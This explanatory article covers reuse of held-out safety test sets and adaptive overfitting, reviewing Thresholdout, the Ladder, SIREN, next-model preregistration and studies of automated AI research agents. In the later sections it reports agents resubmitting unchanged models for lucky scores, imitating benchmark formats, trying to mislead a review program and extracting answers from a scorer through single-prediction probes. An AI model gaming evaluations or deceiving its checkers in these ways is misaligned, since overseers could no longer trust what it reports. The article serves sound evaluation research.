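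Suppose a researcher tests 100 wordings of a system prompt on 2,000 held-out prompts, and none of the wordings changes the unsafe rate on average. Each wording changes the label on 19% of prompts, for the better as often as for the worse. The standard error of each measured change is just under 1 percentage point, so if the errors are independent, the best wording will seem to lower the unsafe rate by about 2.4 points because of the ordinary winner's curse. If the researcher wrote all the wordings before testing any of them, a correction for 100 tests will usually prevent a false claim.

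The damage is much greater when earlier results determine what the researcher tests next. Suppose the researcher could add any of 100 sentences to the system prompt. Each one changes the label on about 10 of the 2,000 prompts, again for the better as often as for the worse. The best single sentence will seem to help by only about 0.4 points. But if the researcher combines all the sentences that seemed to help, and their effects add up, the combination will seem to help by about 6 points on the same prompts. That is more than five standard errors from zero, even though the effect on new prompts will be zero.

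Correcting for the 101 tests would not prevent this mistake, because the p-value would be far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005. The researcher tested only one combination, but used the first 100 results to choose it from 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, all of which belong to the candidate family.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar demonstration by the statistician David Freedman. He picked the variables that seemed to predict an outcome, then used only those variables in a regression on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships even though none existed.

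### One test per set

The simplest remedy is to use each held-out set for one test and then move its prompts to the discovery set. Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values remain valid for that test, because no earlier result from those prompts could have influenced the choice of what to test.

Using a separate set of held-out prompts for each test takes a lot of prompts. Splitting 2,000 prompts into ten sets of 200 raises the standard error of each test from about 1 point to about 3. Running ten tests with the precision of the full 2,000 would take 20,000 prompts. That may be practical when a program can generate and score them, but not when experts have to write the prompts or label the answers.

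A researcher can reuse a set more safely by learning less from it each time. Ten earlier tests that each returned only "pass" or "fail" have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories, so they could lead to at most 1,024 different choices for the next test. Dividing 0.05 by 1,024 gives a threshold that allows for every possible choice. If the researcher had also agreed to stop after a second failure, only the 11 histories with at most one failure could lead to another test, and the threshold would be about 0.0045. Dwork and colleagues use this reasoning in their SparseValidate method. Exact scores allow far more histories than pass-or-fail results, which is why the researcher with 100 sentences could go so wrong.

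### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, a program that stands between the researcher and the held-out set. The researcher can analyse the discovery set freely but can learn about the held-out set only through the program. For each claim, the program follows these steps:

1. Calculate the average on the discovery set and on the held-out set.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison.
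3. If the gap is small, confirm the discovery result and reveal nothing else.
4. If the gap is large, return the held-out average with random noise added.

In the example with 100 sentences, each sentence has a tiny measured effect in both sets, so with a threshold of 4 points the program would confirm nearly all of the discovery results. The researcher would learn almost nothing about which sentences happened to do well on the held-out prompts, and would therefore have to choose the best combination using the discovery set. That combination would seem to help by about 6 points on the discovery set and about zero on the held-out set, and the program would report the difference.

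The method relies on differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data by limiting how much any one record can affect a published answer. If no single prompt has much effect on what the researcher learns, tailoring a mitigation to the particular prompts in the set is hard. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of claims the program can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out prompts, but the number of times it can report a large gap can grow only with the square of that number.

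The guarantee assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population, so prompts that share a template would have to count as a single observation. It also covers averages of scores between 0 and 1, so a researcher would have to rescale the paired difference, which runs from −1 to 1. The noise is a bigger problem in small categories, where it could hide a modest effect. The researcher also can't read the held-out answers to learn why a mitigation failed, because that would reveal much more than the program allows.

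### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) considers machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle, which runs such competitions, limits how often teams can submit and how precisely it reports scores. It also keeps part of the test data private for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but public leaderboard scores can still become inflated.

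In the Ladder, the organizer chooses a step size, η. If a submission's error rate is more than η below the last reported rate, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the last reported rate. If the error rate is the unsafe rate and η is 1 percentage point, five versions of a mitigation might produce the following results.

| Version | Measured unsafe rate | Reported rate |
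|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 23% |
| 4 | 24.1% | 23% |
| 5 | 22.9% | 23% |

This would stop the researcher with 100 sentences, because almost certainly no single sentence would change the reported rate. The researcher could not tell from the reports which sentences to combine.

The proof counts possible histories, as in the pass-or-fail example. The reported rate can improve at most about 1/η times, so even a long series of submissions has relatively few possible histories. With n test items and k submissions, the largest error in the best reported score is, with high probability, at most on the order of

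(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under Kaggle's rule, the largest error can grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if all submissions are fixed in advance.

The guarantee is very loose for the sizes common in safety tests. With 2,000 prompts and 100 submissions, the theorem allows an error of more than 25 points, and guaranteeing an error within 5 points would take hundreds of thousands of prompts. Actual errors may be much smaller, because the theorem covers the worst possible strategy. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder and Kaggle's rule with submissions designed to inflate the score. The Ladder's scores were only slightly biased, while scores under Kaggle's rule quickly became less accurate. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

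The attack and competition experiments used a version that sets its own step size, so the organizer doesn't have to choose η. This version releases a score only if the improvement is statistically significant.

The Ladder is less suitable for studying harm. A version that makes the model much less safe gets the same report as one that changes nothing, because neither is an improvement. Each prompt category would also need its own Ladder, and the researcher could learn something about the held-out prompts from each one. Multiple accounts cause a similar problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. A team of AI agents, each with its own Ladder, could also weaken the protection.

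### Freezing a shortlist with SIREN

Thresholdout and the Ladder control what researchers learn during a search. SIREN, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, starts after the search has ended. It estimates how well a shortlist of candidates, such as different system prompts, will perform when a fixed rule chooses among them:

1. Freeze the shortlist and take a separate pool of test items that the search never used.
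2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring part and an evaluation part.
3. Score every candidate on the first part and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the second part, using those weights.
5. Repeat with other random divisions and average the results.

SIREN estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly giving the items random weights, much as León and Anderson's correction does. An item can affect the estimate by changing the candidates' weights when it is in the scoring part, and by changing the result when it is in the evaluation part. The method accounts for both effects without repeating the original search. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

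They tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam for language models. With each of eleven models, they searched for better prompts using four amounts of computing, either at random or with DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts. The table compares SIREN with reporting the top candidate's score on the whole evaluation pool. The errors are average differences from a common reference score, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often each method was right about whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

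| Questions and search | Error, top score | Error, SIREN | Correct, top score | Correct, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

This comparison strongly favours SIREN. The reference score applies SIREN's own weighting rule to the same scores, averaged over 100,000 random divisions instead of SIREN's ten, so the two were likely to agree. The rule also weights candidates almost equally. Each weight is proportional to exp(score/τ), with τ set to 1, so candidates scoring 70% and 80% get weights of about 47% and 53%. The resulting score is close to a plain average, and a developer who plans to deploy the best candidate could reasonably expect a higher one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge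 that the other methods' errors partly reflect a different choice rule, and they compare each method with its own target in an appendix.

Making τ smaller gives more weight to the top candidate, but choosing a single winner breaks the smoothness that the proof requires. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the rule picked one winner, compared with at least 93.7% with smooth weights. The guarantee also applies only to the frozen shortlist. It does not cover a second run of SIREN on the same pool if the researcher wrote a new candidate after seeing the first result, because the pool has then been used to guide the search.

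### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

AI agents can now test mitigations far faster than people can, which makes it harder to avoid reusing held-out prompts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. The work took place in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

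For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it. A separate program then tested the model on several safety benchmarks and posted the results to a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents. The table lists the benchmarks, the number of methods tried, and the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the winning method closed.

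| Behaviour | Methods tried | Optimized benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 151 | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, verbalized calibration, AbstentionBench | SciQ | 39% |
| Power seeking | 162 | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
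| Deception | 163 | MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on EU privacy law | 57% |
| Hallucination | 200 | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Reward hacking | 44 | Tests of reward-seeking choices and rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 96% |
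| Social bias | 170 | Reference letters, professional bios, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people | 60% |

The gap closed is a geometric mean over the optimized benchmarks, so a method scores zero if any of them fails to improve. This makes it harder to win by doing well on only one test. The researchers also found that optimizing a single benchmark did not produce results that generalized.

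Scores alone are enough to overfit a benchmark, as in the example with 100 sentences. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' argument that the agents could not overfit because they never saw the test examples. They acknowledge elsewhere that the winner's score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. If a behaviour has four benchmarks of 200 examples each, the model starts at about 50%, and all 150 methods are equally good, luck would add roughly 9 percentage points to the winner's figure. That could be a substantial part of the 26% for sycophancy but only a small part of the 82% for deception.

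The same bias affects the comparison with human researchers. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method did better than the best human idea on all seven. But each behaviour had only about four human ideas, and the people could not revise theirs after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

### The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits

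The hidden benchmarks provide better evidence. For all ten behaviours, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods made no difference there, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 attempts. The hidden benchmarks for power seeking and privacy violations each came from a benchmark the agents had optimized, so these two results show a narrower kind of generalization than the others.

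Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods for two further tests. This selection slightly inflates each chosen method's score on its hidden benchmark, but it doesn't affect the top-of-the-leaderboard results above. One of the tests applied the chosen methods to larger models, and the gains persisted. It used the same hidden benchmarks, however, so any luck from their particular examples could have carried over.

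The other test avoided this problem by using Petri, a program in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers ran Petri with conversations of one, three and five turns, and did not use its results to select anything in the main experiment. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. Because Petri also used new scenarios, this is the study's strongest evidence that the methods changed more than benchmark scores.

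In two later experiments, however, the agents optimized the Petri score. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Petri was no longer an untouched test in that experiment, and because 65% is the highest of many scores, the true difference from the released model may be larger.

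Reuse can also hide side effects. Every method had to pass the same three tests of general ability, including 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. A method failed only if its confidence interval was entirely below the original model's. Chen and colleagues say this rule would not reliably catch a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Methods that were lucky on those 200 prompts were more likely to pass, so losses on new prompts could be larger.

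### Resubmitting for a lucky score

After each run, another AI system checked the agents' work for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged cases in full. The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group.

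Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and none became a reported method. But excluding exact reruns removes only the most obvious way to benefit from luck. An agent that makes 20 trivial changes to a method gets almost the same benefit as one that resubmits it 20 times, and may be following the rules. Selecting the highest score biases the result upward whether or not anyone intended to cheat.

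Resubmitting an unchanged model would be less rewarding if the evaluator saved its first score and returned it on every later attempt. A Ladder would also help with trivially modified models, since small fluctuations would not change the reported score. Neither method would replace a final test on unused prompts.

### The earlier weak-to-strong study

An earlier experiment shows how much a result can shrink outside the data used to find it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

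On a set of chat tasks, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic then tried the best two methods on other kinds of task:

| Method | Held-out maths | Held-out coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best on chat | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

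The best method's coding score was still about double the human baseline, but half of its score on chat. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, a method from the study produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's page describes this as the most effective method, while the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), describes it as one of the top methods and gives its chat score as 0.78. The researchers tested only one method this way and think they may have adapted it poorly, so the trial doesn't rule out the other methods.

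The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the highest score, and used it to train the next generation of models.

Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing their prediction for one example, leaving the rest unchanged and checking whether the score went up. If it did, the new prediction was correct. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The Ladder would hide the effect of changing a single prediction as long as that changed the score by much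 less than the step size.

The August study closed several of these gaps. Its agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, and could not access the hidden benchmarks.

### When test prompts enter the training data

A held-out set can also become less reliable if later models train on it. Once researchers publish a set of safety prompts, the prompts and discussions of the right answers may end up in those models' training data. A model's response to a well-known prompt might then not represent how it behaves on similar requests.

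The distortion can go in either direction. In 2024, Scheurer and co-authors published a scenario in which a model is under pressure to trade on inside information. Later tests ran the original prompt and 200 rewordings of various lengths 100 times each. Llama 3.3 agreed to the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only about 1% of runs with shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

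These results show that one famous prompt can be a poor guide to how a model behaves on other prompts in the same category, but they don't establish that Llama 3.3 saw the scenario in training. Rewordings of about the same length also led to more violations, so length or complexity may explain part of the difference. Scheurer and co-authors had also included a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and remove the data before training.

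Leaked prompts can make a mitigation that involves extra training look more effective than it is. If the training data contain the test prompts with safe answers, the unsafe rate may fall sharply on those prompts and stay the same on similar ones. This error is less likely with a system prompt, because the same trained model answers with and without it. But if that model has already learned to refuse the published prompts, the system prompt has little left to improve on them.

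Keeping the test prompts private reduces these risks, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the prompts fit their categories, whether many are rewordings of one request, or whether the judge labelled the answers correctly. Published safety tests have repeatedly had problems like these. An organization could publish some examples and let independent reviewers inspect the rest, or release the whole set after replacing it. It would also need to consider who sees the prompts during testing, since running them through a company's online service sends them to that company.

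### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration is hard to verify when a researcher can run an entire language-model experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that no one can test yet. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released after registration.

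Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where an honest analysis should find nothing. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them, because suitable AI tools were not yet widely available. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt wording and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as successfully hacked if it led the model to label at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

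| Task | Hacked results | No longer hacked with the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Much of this protection probably comes from removing lucky results. A model that guessed at random on the food diaries would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, and 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings (24%) reached it. Hacked results carried over to the next model 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination succeeded. On the peer reviews, 26% of hacks carried over, while 12% of all usable results succeeded. This suggests that some prompt wordings bias several models in the same way,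 although the numbers are small.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the method misses real effects. They resampled the food diaries to make the second day lower in calories more often, and found that the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The confidence intervals overlapped at every strength of effect, though this doesn't prove that the detection rates were equal. The median wait for a new qualifying model would have been about 10 days over the period they studied.

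Committing to a plan in advance matters more than using a new model. Four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher who waited for a new model and then searched freely could still get a false result. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Public registries reduce this risk by blocking near-identical plans or eventually making all plans public.

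The method is less suitable for confirming that a mitigation helps a particular model. If the effect disappears on the next model, the original finding may have been luck, or the two models may differ. The method is more useful for checking the judge. A researcher who has tried a dozen wordings of the judge's instructions could settle on one, use it unchanged with the next suitable judge model, and have people label a sample of the answers to check the judge's accuracy. The mitigation and the model under test would stay the same, and the researcher would still need fresh prompts to confirm the category effect.
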